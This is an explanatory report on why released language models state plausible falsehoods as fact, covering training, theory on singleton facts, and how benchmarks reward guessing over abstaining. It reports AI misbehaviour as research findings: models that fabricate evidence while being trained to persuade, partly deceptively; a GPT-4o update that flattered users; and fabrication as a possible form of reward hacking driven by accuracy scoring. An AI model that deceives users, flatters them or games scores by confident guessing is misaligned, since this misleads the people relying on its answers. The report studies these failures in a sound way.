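# Why confident fabrication survives in released language models, and what drives its correction

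## What confident fabrication is, and where a developer could catch it

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using probabilities learned from a very large body of writing. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on such models. When a user asks about something obscure, these assistants sometimes reply with a specific, well-formed statement that is false. Most researchers call this hallucination, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes it as a fundamental challenge for all large language models. This report uses a narrower term, confident fabrication, for a plausible false statement that a model gives as fact, with no sign of doubt.

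In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three assistants what "PGGB" stands for, an example they report in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude named an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek began with "Of course!" and answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Kalai and colleagues give the correct expansion as the Production Guild of Great Britain. Any of the three assistants could have abstained by replying "I don't know" or asking where the user had met the acronym, but none did.

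### Faults that look the same on the screen

A model can also be wrong because its training text was wrong. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, distinguish these errors from confabulations, which are wrong answers that can change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Repeating the question can help tell the two apart. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with an instruction to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. If it had learned one wrong date from a web page, it would more likely have repeated that date. The test is only rough, since a model may also give the same invented answer each time.

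*HAD* (2025), a paper on detecting hallucinations, instead classifies them by content, according to whether a statement contradicts established knowledge or introduces something with no basis in the world. Under that scheme, "Perfect Guard Group Buy" is a fabrication and a wrong birthday for a real person is a contradiction. The same guessing probably produces both, so classifying by cause seems better.

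Deliberate deception is harder to separate from confident fabrication, because the difference lies inside the model. *HACK* (2025) takes from earlier work a distinction between dishonesty, where an answer departs from the model's internal "beliefs", and non-truthfulness, where the answer is false whatever those beliefs are. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) likewise lists invented facts under both plain behaviour and goal-directed strategy. Telling the two apart therefore takes a test beyond reading the answer. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) ran one on models that had fabricated evidence while being trained to persuade. The researchers showed fabricated claims to saved versions of the model and counted how often each version accepted them as true evidence. Versions from later in training accepted the same claims more often, and every version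 accepted them more often when questioned within its persuasive role than when asked directly. The paper attributes some fabrications to deception, but others were not lies in any useful sense, because the model could not reliably recognise them as false.

The last error similar to confident fabrication is misreading. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, separates factuality hallucination, which conflicts with knowledge of the world, from faithfulness hallucination, which conflicts with the material the model was given. If an assistant summarises a contract and reports a clause that isn't in it, that is a faithfulness hallucination, and anyone with the contract can check it. In the "PGGB" case, the user had no such document to check the answer against.

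Most test scores don't reflect these distinctions. A wrong date fails to match the answer key whether the model invented it or copied it, so a measured error rate includes some copied mistakes as well as invented ones.

### Pretraining

Developers first train a model to predict the next word across a huge collection of text. That text carries no labels for true and false; as OpenAI points out, the model gets only positive examples of fluent language. (Learning theory gives reasons to expect some false statements even if every training sentence were true.)

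This stage produces a model that continues text but is not yet an assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows how Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model, continues the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It correctly names George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, a gambling law and facts about the calendar for 2009.

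During pretraining, a developer watches the loss, which measures how little probability the model gave to the words that actually came next. The loss averages over all the text, and rare facts make up very little of it, so a model can reach a good loss while having no information about most people's birthdays. A developer could learn more by looking at the probabilities themselves. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that pretrained models are fairly well calibrated, meaning that their certainty matches how often they are right. A calibrated model should spread its probability thinly over many dates for a birthday it never saw, and a developer could see that uncertainty in the probabilities. But the model generates text by drawing one of those dates, and in the text that date looks the same as one to which the model had given 99%.

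### Post-training

Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Lambert divides it into instruction tuning, where the model imitates example answers; preference tuning, where it learns from people's choices between answers; and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, for tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result. Tülu 3 405B, a different model that has had such training, completes the same opening in two sentences, with Bush's name and the dates of his terms. This stage gives the answer its finished, self-contained form, which a false answer can take as easily as a true one.

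Preference tuning needs a way to turn human opinion into a number. Raters see a prompt and two candidate answers and pick the one they prefer. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a score r(x, y). *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the usual link between scores and choices:

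P(rater prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

If two answers have equal scores, the formula predicts that raters will split evenly between them. If one answer leads by one point, the formula predicts that raters will choose it about 73% of the time, and with a two-point lead, about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula, which raises the scores of winning answers relative to losing ones. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the reward model stands in for the human, so developers need far fewer human judgements.

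Reinforcement learning then uses the scores. The language model writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores each one, and an algorithm (in the classic recipe, proximal policy optimization) adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Left alone, this process can drift into odd text that happens to score well. The standard objective described in *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) therefore subtracts a penalty that grows as the model's outputs move away from those of the version it started from:

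maximise: average r(x, y) − β × (distance from the starting model),

where β sets the strength of the penalty and the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ.

Suppose a rater compares "Perfect Guard Group Buy" with "I don't know", cannot tell that the first is false, and prefers it because it looks more helpful. The reward model, which has no record of the rater's reason or of which answer is true, learns to score the specific answer higher. Reinforcement learning then applies this preference to millions of answers that no person reads. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective" and warns of over-optimization, where the score keeps improving after the quality it stands for has stopped improving. A developer therefore cannot tell from a rising average reward alone whether the answers are getting better.

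A developer could have raters check claims before choosing between answers, or compare the reward model's scores for known fabrications with its scores for abstentions. Post-training also removes a good deal of falsehood. Kalai and colleagues point to studies in which training on human feedback reduced conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. An ordinary rater has a fair chance of recognising those errors, but is less likely to recognise an invented acronym.

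### Tests before release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed a candidate model at the time. OpenAI wrote it after withdrawing a GPT-4o update that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. Staff ran the candidate on fixed sets of questions covering mathematics, coding, chat and general usefulness. Experienced testers also talked to it in sessions they called "vibe checks". Safety evaluations followed, and then an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave a small number of users the new version and compared their ratings and usage with those for the old one.

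Developers can see fabrication most clearly by testing a model on a fixed set of factual questions with an answer key. Testers who chat with the model notice its tone sooner than a wrong date in a field they do not know, and users in A/B tests have the same difficulty and less time. Finding fabrication does not oblige a developer to act on it, however. In May 2025, OpenAI wrote that the safety evaluations able to block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, while its hallucination evaluations served "more to track overall progress rather than block a launch directly". It promised in the same post to treat hallucination as a possible reason to block a launch. Other developers may have had stricter rules, but under the process OpenAI described, staff could measure fabrication and release the model anyway.

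### Choosing a version

Developers compare many candidates before they ship one. Kalai and colleagues argue that they typically judge methods and select models by headline scores such as accuracy, and that the same scores guide choices of data and architecture along the way. It therefore matters what a score counts. Four measures recur in the evidence:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly. An abstention counts the same as an error.
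- The error rate is the share of all questions answered wrongly. Abstentions are not errors.
- The hallucination rate, as the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis defines it, divides wrong answers by all responses that were not correct, whether wrong, partial or abstaining.
- The net score is correct answers minus wrong answers, with zero for an abstention.

Kalai and colleagues tested two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on 63.2%. o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, and abstained on 2.6%. The prompts did not specify how errors would be scored. Both models date from 2025, so their results illustrate the arithmetic but don't show how current models score.

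| Measure | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.0% | 20.6% | o4-mini |
| Error rate | 20.8% | 76.8% | GPT-5-mini |
| Hallucination rate | 20.8 ÷ (20.8 + 63.2) = 24.8% | 76.8 ÷ (76.8 + 2.6) = 96.7% | GPT-5-mini |
| Net score | 16.0 − 20.8 = −4.8 | 20.6 − 76.8 = −56.2 | GPT-5-mini |

o4-mini ranks first on accuracy but last on the other three measures. It got about 200 more questions right than GPT-5-mini and about 2,400 more wrong, and a developer who looked only at accuracy would miss the additional errors. Even a light penalty of a tenth of a point per wrong answer puts GPT-5-mini ahead, 13.9 to 12.9. It has been proved that accuracy favours guessing in general, not just for this pair of models.

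GPT-5-mini answered 36.8% of the questions, and 57% of those answers were wrong, compared with 79% for o4-mini. Its hallucination rate of 24.8% is easy to misread as the share of its answers that were wrong. A model that never answered would have an error rate, a hallucination rate and a net score of zero. It would beat both models on all three measures despite being useless, so none of the three can replace accuracy by itself.

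The rates also shift between tests. OpenAI's earlier figures for the same benchmark, published under the label gpt-5-thinking-mini, were 22% right, 26% wrong and 52% abstaining, compared with 24%, 75% and 1% for o4-mini. All four measures rank the models in the same order as before, but a difference of a few points between two publications means little. Three of the four people who wrote the 2026 paper work or have worked at OpenAI, which made both models, but the arithmetic does not depend on that.

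### Monitoring and patching

After release, the developer has production traffic (users' real conversations with the system), thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, complaints, and whatever outsiders publish. When a fault comes to light, the developer can patch it. A patch is any change after release meant to stop a known fault, such as a filter, a new instruction to the model, added web search, or retraining.

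These tools can work fast. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI completed the release on a Friday and by Sunday had concluded from early usage and feedback that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. But that fault was flattery, which users can notice in the reply itself. Someone who asks what PGGB stands for usually doesn't know, so they have no particular reason to press thumbs-down on the answer "Perfect Guard Group Buy". The fabrications users report are therefore likely to be the ones they could check, perhaps after acting on them.

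A developer can look for fabrications without waiting for complaints by generating several answers to the same question and checking whether they agree. Farquhar and colleagues group the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one, and measure how widely the answers spread across the groups. Across 30 combinations of task and model, with ten samples per question, this measure scored 0.79, which is roughly the probability that a random wrong answer shows more spread than a random right one. Chance would be 0.5. The method needs no answer key, so it could in principle run on production traffic, but the developer would have to generate each answer many times. It misses errors that the model repeats consistently, and most of the models in those trials were small by present standards.

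### The kinds of evidence

A fabrication can thus slip through at any stage, and different kinds of evidence help explain why. Mathematical argument can establish which errors a training objective or scoring rule would encourage in an idealised model, but not how often a product makes them. Audits of benchmark rules can settle whether the tests that developers compete on give credit for abstaining. Experiments in which researchers change the score or reward and observe the effect on the model provide the best evidence of cause. Studies of human judgement test whether raters and users prefer confident answers and whether they notice false ones. Measurements of systems in service, by developers and outsiders, show how often fabrication occurs in ordinary use. Case histories can show what prompted a particular correction and whether it lasted. Legal and market records show who paid for the error,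 which helps show whether the developer had a reason to fix it.

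## Theory: why models fabricate and why accuracy scoring favours a guess

Kalai and colleagues released their explanation as a preprint in September 2025, and *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026. They argue that a model closely matching its pretraining text will generate some false statements, even if all of that text is true. They also argue that a test that counts only correct answers always favours a guess over an abstention. They need this second argument to explain why post-training, which could in principle remove the errors that pretraining leaves, removes only some of them.

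### From writing a text to judging one

The pretraining part compares generating valid text with deciding whether a given text is valid, which is a job for a classifier (a program that sorts items into classes). Any language model can serve as such a classifier by accepting a text if the probability it gives that text is above some cutoff. Kalai and colleagues prove that if this classifier makes many mistakes, the model must also generate many errors. This result is useful because the causes of mistakes in yes/no classification are already well understood.

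The proof uses a finite set of plausible texts, each of them either valid or an error. The symbols are these (the article writes p̂ where q stands here):

- V is the set of valid texts and E the set of errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in each.
- p is the distribution that the training text comes from. It gives errors no probability at all, so the training data are perfect.
- q is the trained model, and q(x) is the probability that it generates the text x.
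- err is the total probability that q gives to errors, or in other words how often the model generates one.
- err_iiv ("is it valid") is how often the classifier is wrong on a particular test. Half of the test items come from p, and the other half are errors picked at random, each as likely as any other. The classifier accepts x if q(x) is above 1/|E|.
- δ compares two numbers: the probability that the model gives to all the texts above the cutoff, and the probability that p gives to the same texts. δ is the difference between them.

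Theorem 1 then holds for any such p and any model q:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The classifier can make two kinds of mistake, one of which is to accept an error as valid. The model generates each accepted error with probability above 1/|E|, but it appears in the test with probability only 1/(2|E|), because half of the test is divided equally among the |E| errors. So the model generates accepted errors at least twice as often as they appear in the test.

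The other mistakes are valid texts that the classifier rejects. Suppose these make up 20% of the training text. If δ is small, about 20% of the model's output also consists of texts below the cutoff. At most |V| of these texts are valid, and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so valid texts make up at most |V|/|E| of the output below the cutoff, which is very little. Nearly all the rest must be errors. The test gives each valid text half of its training probability, so the rejected texts make up 10% of the test, and the model's errors below the cutoff are again about twice the classifier's mistakes.

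A small example shows how close the bound can be to the actual error rate. The birthdays of 100 people appear equally often in text, and a model has learned 80 of them. For each of the other 20, it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. The classifier accepts the 80 learned birthdays and rejects everything else, so its only mistakes are the 20 true birthdays it rejects. These make up a tenth of the test, so err_iiv is 10%. There are 100 valid statements and 36,400 errors, so |V|/|E| is 0.27%, and δ is zero. The theorem therefore gives an error rate of at least 19.7%, and the actual rate is 19.9%.

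The bound is weaker when there are few ways to be wrong. A true/false question has one wrong answer for one right answer, so the ratio is 1 and the theorem gives no minimum error rate. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions. They also expect errors in the training text to make real error rates higher.

### Why the bound stops at pretraining

Much of the argument depends on δ being small. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, because δ compares the model with the training text at only one cutoff. A model that gave every text the same probability would have a δ of zero despite having learned nothing.

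Pretraining tends to make δ small because a large δ means that a simple adjustment would reduce the model's loss. Suppose the model gives 30% of its probability to texts above the cutoff, while the training distribution gives them 40%. Raising the probabilities of all those texts slightly, and lowering the others to compensate, would then reduce the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that the slope of the loss under this adjustment equals δ. Training should therefore bring δ close to zero if the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment.

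An assistant that abstains does not meet this condition. Suppose the model in the birthday example outputs "I don't know" for the 20 people whose dates it lacks, and the training text contains no such replies. The model then makes no errors. The classifier's error rate is still 10%, but δ rises to 20% because a fifth of the model's output never appears in the training text, so the bound falls below zero. The theorem therefore sets a minimum error rate for a calibrated pretrained model, but a finished assistant can have a lower one.

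Kalai and colleagues accept this, and write that aligned models "should be poorly calibrated". The OpenAI preprint reproduces a comparison in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. "Calibrated" here means matching the training text, so an assistant could become less calibrated in this sense and still give reliable estimates of its own confidence.

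In Kalai and colleagues' analysis, adding abstentions to the training text does not eliminate the errors. People write "I don't know" when they lack the answer themselves, which has little to do with whether a model has it. A model that copied them could abstain at the right overall rate and still invent dates when it does answer.

### Facts that appear only once

Facts that follow no pattern make the theorem more concrete. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example of the publication year of *The Shining*, 1977. No rule yields that date, so a model can learn it only from text that mentions it. By contrast, a model that has learned to add can get a new sum right.

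For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on a pretrained model's error rate from the singleton rate. This rate is the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples. If 20% of the mentions of birthdays are of ones that appear only once, the model should make errors on at least about 20% of birthday questions, with common questions counting for more. The singleton rate is a share of mentions, not of people. For example, if eight of ten sentences about birthdays are about Einstein and the other two are about two different strangers, the singleton rate is 20%, even though two of the three people are mentioned only once.

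The singleton rate, the share of sentences whose fact appears only once, estimates how often the next sentence will state a birthday that is missing from the data. If we remove one of the ten sentences at random, the chance that the other nine don't mention its fact is two in ten, which is the singleton rate. Alan Turing devised the estimate, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

When a birthday is missing from the training data, the classifier can do no better than chance. Kalai and colleagues prove this by supposing that someone picks the true date at random after training, which changes nothing because the model had no information about it. If the classifier accepts 100 of the 365 dates, it rejects the true date with probability 265/365 and accepts a random wrong date with probability 100/365. These two error probabilities add up to 1 however many dates it accepts, so it is wrong half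 the time on a test with equal numbers of true and false dates. Theorem 1 doubles this error rate, so a calibrated model that offers a date for a missing birthday will almost always be wrong.

The full statement, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, includes some correction terms:

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays) and N is the number of training examples. With a singleton rate of 20%, a δ of zero and 100 million examples, the minimum error rate is about 18%. With one million examples it is about 8%, and with 10,000 the formula gives no minimum. So the round figure of 20% suits very large collections of text. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model whose error rate barely exceeds the singleton rate, so a much higher minimum can't be proved from the same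 assumptions.

### Capitals, birthdays and book references

Country capitals appear many times in any large body of text, so their singleton rate is close to zero. The bound therefore gives no reason to expect errors, and models rarely get them wrong. How often a birthday appears depends on the person. A celebrity's appears in many places, while someone else's may appear only once, in an obituary. Kalai and colleagues expect many details in the notes of town meetings to be singletons as well.

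Invented references to books and articles are harder to explain. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, point out that even papers nobody cites tend to appear in several places, such as indexes and researchers' web pages and CVs. The singleton rate for references should therefore be low, yet models have often invented them. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives only a minimum rate of fabrication, but it means rarity probably isn't the main cause.

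Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a worse store of titles than a database. Kalai and Vempala mention limited capacity, since the model's parameters also have to encode many other kinds of information. In statistical terms, this is a poor model, meaning one that can't represent the facts well however often they appear in the training data.

A model's design can cause errors that more data will not fix. The trigram model, a design from the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of", which doesn't indicate whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If sentences about "she" and "he" are equally common, it will get half of them wrong. Letter counting seems to be a modern case, because models receive text as tokens rather than letters. In ten trials reported in the OpenAI preprint, DeepSeek-V3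 gave the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which spelled the word out before answering, correctly gave 1.

This explanation of invented references is plausible but untested. Kalai and colleagues infer the low singleton rate from how publishing works but have not measured it in a training corpus. If they are right, looking references up in a database should help a good deal, as Kalai and Vempala also suggest.

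### Checks on the singleton bound

The singleton bound extends a theorem by Kalai and Vempala, which did not include prompts or abstentions. They called facts that appear once in the training data "monofacts", and proved that the hallucination rate is at least the monofact rate minus miscalibration and two terms that are usually small. Their simplest version assumes that all claims missing from the training data are equally likely to be true. The *Nature* version similarly assumes that the right answer to each question is picked at random from the possible answers.

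Real facts often follow patterns that a model can learn. Kalai and Vempala give the example of what people eat for lunch, and accept that a model could hallucinate less by learning the habits of predictable eaters. *Innovation* (2026) finds that without one of the earlier theorem's regularity assumptions, the guaranteed minimum hallucination rate shrinks as the training corpus grows, and eventually disappears. So the bound applies best to arbitrary facts, and it's unclear how much of what users ask about is arbitrary.

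Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on models small enough to control. They trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on samples of 10,000 film records. Each record listed an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and the researchers varied how often records repeated. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. The monofact rate alone would suggest a rise twice as steep, but the theorem subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. Miao and Kearns did not strictly check the inequality, treating it instead as a guide to how the three quantities move together.

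They also raised miscalibration deliberately, to see whether hallucination would fall. They fine-tuned four older transformer models, two from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family, on synthetic biographies. In one T5 run with a monofact rate of 28%, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times late in training, and the hallucination rate fell by about 40%. They attribute this to the model becoming overconfident about the repeated facts and so generating fewer claims it had barely learned. This fits the theory, in which a model can avoid errors by departing from the training distribution.

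The results were weaker for GPT-2, where repeating examples early in training reduced hallucination by 8–10% and repeating them late increased it. GPT-2 is closer in design to most current assistants, so the smaller reduction is probably the better estimate for them.

This is good evidence that the mechanism exists, but only in models that are tiny by current standards and trained on artificial data. The review was also not independent. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which published the work in February 2026, lists the reviewers as "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", apparently the two people whose theorem it tests.

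### Is fabrication unavoidable?

Some researchers make a stronger claim, that no language model could be free of hallucination. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) argues for this with diagonalization, the method Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) give a simple version in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*. They list the models in some family as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible questions as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. They then define the true answer to s₀ as something other than h₀'s reply, the true answer to s₁ as something other than h₁'s reply, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong about at least one question, whatever its size or training. *Hallucination is Inevitable* extends the result to infinitely many questions per model, and to every model that a computer could run.

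Mohsin and colleagues add an argument from the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop running. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this correctly for every program. If a language model got only a finite number of cases wrong, someone could build such an algorithm by listing the right answers to those cases in a table and using the model for all the others. So the model must be wrong in infinitely many cases.

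These arguments do not allow for a harmless "I don't know". In the halting proof, the model can reply only 0 or 1. In the diagonal proof, any reply that differs from the true answer counts as a hallucination, including an abstention. The OpenAI preprint gives the counterexample of a program that has a database of questions and answers and a calculator, says "I don't know" to everything else, and so never states a falsehood. OpenAI says hallucinations are not inevitable "because language models can abstain when uncertain". Santosh Vempala said in a talk on his work with OpenAI researchers that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

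Both sides can be right, because they use the word "hallucination" differently. No model can answer every question correctly, but a model can decline the questions it would get wrong. Confident fabrication means stating something false, so the inevitability theorems don't show that it is unavoidable.

Even a model that always answers might not fail often in practice. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a stronger form of the theorem, in which every model fails infinitely often on the same set of acceptable answers. But as its title suggests, infinitely many failures can still be rare. For example, there are infinitely many questions more than a million words long, but people hardly ever ask them.

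A system limited to a database and a calculator would make a poor assistant. The OpenAI preprint cites proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text. Avoiding all fabrication may therefore mean giving up some useful answers. This tradeoff doesn't explain the "PGGB" case, where an assistant could easily have asked for more context.

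### Why a guess outscores an abstention

Kalai and colleagues argue that confident fabrication survives because the usual tests reward guessing. They call a grader binary if it scores every response 0 or 1 and every abstention 0. Their Observation 1 is that under binary grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

Under accuracy scoring, an abstention always scores 0. Since the possible answers are finite in number and at least one is correct, at least one must have some chance of being correct given the model's beliefs, so its expected score is above 0. With no information about someone's birthday, a model can still name a date and be right one time in 365. Over 1,000 such questions, it would get about three right and 997 wrong, for an accuracy of 0.3%, compared with 0% for a model that abstained every time.

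Now suppose that a wrong answer costs L points, a correct one still earns 1, and an abstention scores 0. If the model has a probability c of being right, its expected score from answering is

c − (1 − c) × L

This is above zero when c is greater than L/(1 + L). That value is the correctness threshold, t. A tester who wants answers only above a given threshold can turn the formula round and set L = t/(1 − t). For a model that is 60% sure, the penalty makes a large difference:

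| Penalty for an error (L) | Threshold (t) | Expected score from answering | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy) | 0% | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 (net score) | 50% | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 75% | 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 | Abstain |
| 9 | 90% | 0.6 − 3.6 = −3.0 | Abstain |

A tester can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving t points for an abstention and none for an error. If t is 0.75 and a correct answer earns 1 point, a model with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.6 on average by answering and 0.75 by abstaining.

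India's JEE entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT used penalties of this kind or something equivalent, and students knew the rules in advance. Kalai and colleagues propose doing the same for models with an open rubric, which states the penalty in the question.

The formula does not specify how large L should be. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues, citing the December 2025 version, call this ranking vague. Any penalty above zero is compatible with it. With L at 0.01, a model should answer whenever it is more than 1% sure, and with L at 99, only when it is more than 99% sure. The right value depends on the use. They point out that an invented acronym does less harm than an invented capacity limit for an elevator. But accuracy scoring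 contradicts the ranking at any level of harm, because it gives a wrong answer and no answer the same score.

### What the scoring argument leaves open

Observation 1 explains guessing better than it explains confidence. Suppose a model writes "possibly 30 September, but I'm not sure", and the date is right. If the grader gives full credit, binary grading gives the model no reason to leave out the doubt. The model loses credit only if the grader treats the hedged answer as an abstention. Kalai and colleagues say that their division of answers into correct, incorrect and abstaining is deliberately simple, and that tests should eventually handle phrases such as "I would guess". The confident tone may well have another source, such as raters who prefer it.

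*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) identifies another gap in the analysis by Kalai and colleagues, which names two causes of invented citations but doesn't separate them empirically. A model might invent a citation because it can't retrieve the real one, or because training rewarded it for not abstaining. The paper proposes to separate these causes by comparing questions about obscure but real items with questions that have no answer. The model can retrieve about equally little in both cases, but the honest answer differs. The paper presents this as a complement to the theory, not a correction, and doesn't dispute the mathematics.

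The largest gap in the theory is that the proof shows what a score rewards, but not how much the score influences developers. Accuracy probably has some influence, since developers compare models by it and most of the popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed use binary grading. But OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it abstained on most SimpleQA questions and scored below o4-mini on accuracy. GPT-5-mini may have done better on other tests, but a developer that cared only about accuracy would have had a strong reason to train it to answer those questions.

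## Audits of tests: what benchmarks and leaderboards count

The proof that guessing scores better than abstaining applies only to tests that give no credit for abstaining, so its practical importance depends on how many of the tests developers compete on work this way. In June 2025, Kalai and colleagues read the grading rules of ten popular benchmarks (sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring). On nine, a model gains essentially nothing by replying "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives a little credit for it, but possibly less than for an answer that contains false statements.

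### Ten popular tests

Kalai and colleagues took the tests from four leaderboards, which rank models by score. HELM Capabilities combines five existing tests and the Open LLM Leaderboard combines six. Three tests appear on both, so the two leaderboards supply eight different tests. SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), each with its own leaderboard, bring the total to ten.

| Test | Leaderboard | Task | Credit for "I don't know" |
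|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | HELM and Open LLM | Multiple-choice questions on academic subjects | None |
| GPQA | HELM and Open LLM | Multiple-choice science questions | None |
| IFEval | HELM and Open LLM | Writing text that follows detailed instructions | Almost certainly none |
| Omni-MATH | HELM | Olympiad mathematics | None |
| WildBench | HELM | Requests from real users | A little |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Open LLM | 23 tasks with multiple-choice or exact answers | None |
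| MATH, level 5 | Open LLM | Competition mathematics | None |
| MuSR | Open LLM | Reasoning in several steps | None |
| SWE-bench | Its own | Fixing reported faults in software | None |
| HLE | Its own | Expert-level questions in dozens of fields | None |

On SWE-bench, a model that submits a broken fix scores the same as one that reports it can't find a fix. The multiple-choice tests don't offer "I don't know" as an option.

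Developers pay attention to these tests. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro included results for GPQA, SWE-bench and HLE. OpenAI has published results for the same three, or versions of them, and for IFEval and MATH.

Of the ten tests, WildBench is the most like ordinary use and the only one whose treatment of abstentions isn't obvious. A language model grades each reply from 1 to 10. The rubric assigns 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem in a meaningful way, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some issues, such as factual errors or hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues infer from this wording that "I don't know" could get a 3, because it doesn't solve the user's problem, while an answer with an invented detail gets a 5. A grader might be more generous to an abstention that asked a sensible question, such as where the user had seen "PGGB".

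Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that language models used as graders sometimes mark long, incorrect answers as correct, even in mathematics. Such errors would favour an elaborate fabrication over a short admission of ignorance, regardless of the official scoring rule.

### How far the audit reaches

Kalai and colleagues audited only ten tests, which they picked for popularity. HELM has hundreds of tests, and on some of them "I don't know" can be the right answer. One question in the Bias Benchmark for QA, on HELM's safety leaderboard, is who probably planted a bomb when a Christian and a Muslim both fled the scene. The right answer is that nobody can tell. The audit therefore shows how the most prominent leaderboards score abstentions, but not how all tests do. It also leaves out leaderboards built on human votes, which have no answer key.

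Several of the ten tests have little to do with invented facts. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a post announcing a test that penalises errors, Artificial Analysis argues that an attempt that might fail can be useful in coding, but that making up facts is never useful. On this view, binary grading is reasonable for SWE-bench, because a programmer can run the code and see whether it works. Training a model to attempt every coding task might still make it more willing to guess at facts such as birthdays, but the audit can't show whether this happens.

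The two people who selected the benchmarks work or have worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in putting part of the blame on other people's tests. But the grading rules are public, so anyone can check the findings. The audit's age is a bigger problem, because the Open LLM Leaderboard stopped updating in 2025 and developers have moved on to harder tests.

However, a check of a current index gives a similar result. Version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely quoted ranking, combines nine tests. The firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes how each is scored. AA-Omniscience appears to be the only one that explicitly scores an abstention above a wrong answer. The others mostly count completed tasks or correct answers.

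### Calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam

HLE also measures calibration error, which might seem to fill the gap. The model is instructed to give a confidence with each answer, and the calibration error is how far the stated confidence is from the actual rate of correct answers. If a model gives 90% confidence throughout and gets 10% right, its calibration error is 80 percentage points. When Kalai and colleagues wrote, most models had calibration errors above 70%.

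They give two extreme cases to show why calibration error doesn't measure fabrication. A model that states 0% confidence in every answer has a calibration error of zero if all its answers are wrong and 100% if they are all right.

A false answer marked "0% confident" isn't a confident fabrication, since the reader has been warned. But users rarely ask for a confidence figure, and a model that gives an honest one on request may otherwise still state the same answer without a caveat. Kalai and colleagues add that some users ignore such warnings, so withholding the answer may be better.

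The HLE figures are still good evidence of overconfidence. Reported accuracy was below 30% at the time, and a model that is right so rarely can have a calibration error above 70% only if it states high confidence in many wrong answers. But the figures don't measure how often the model would have declined to answer if allowed to.

### SimpleQA and what developers publish

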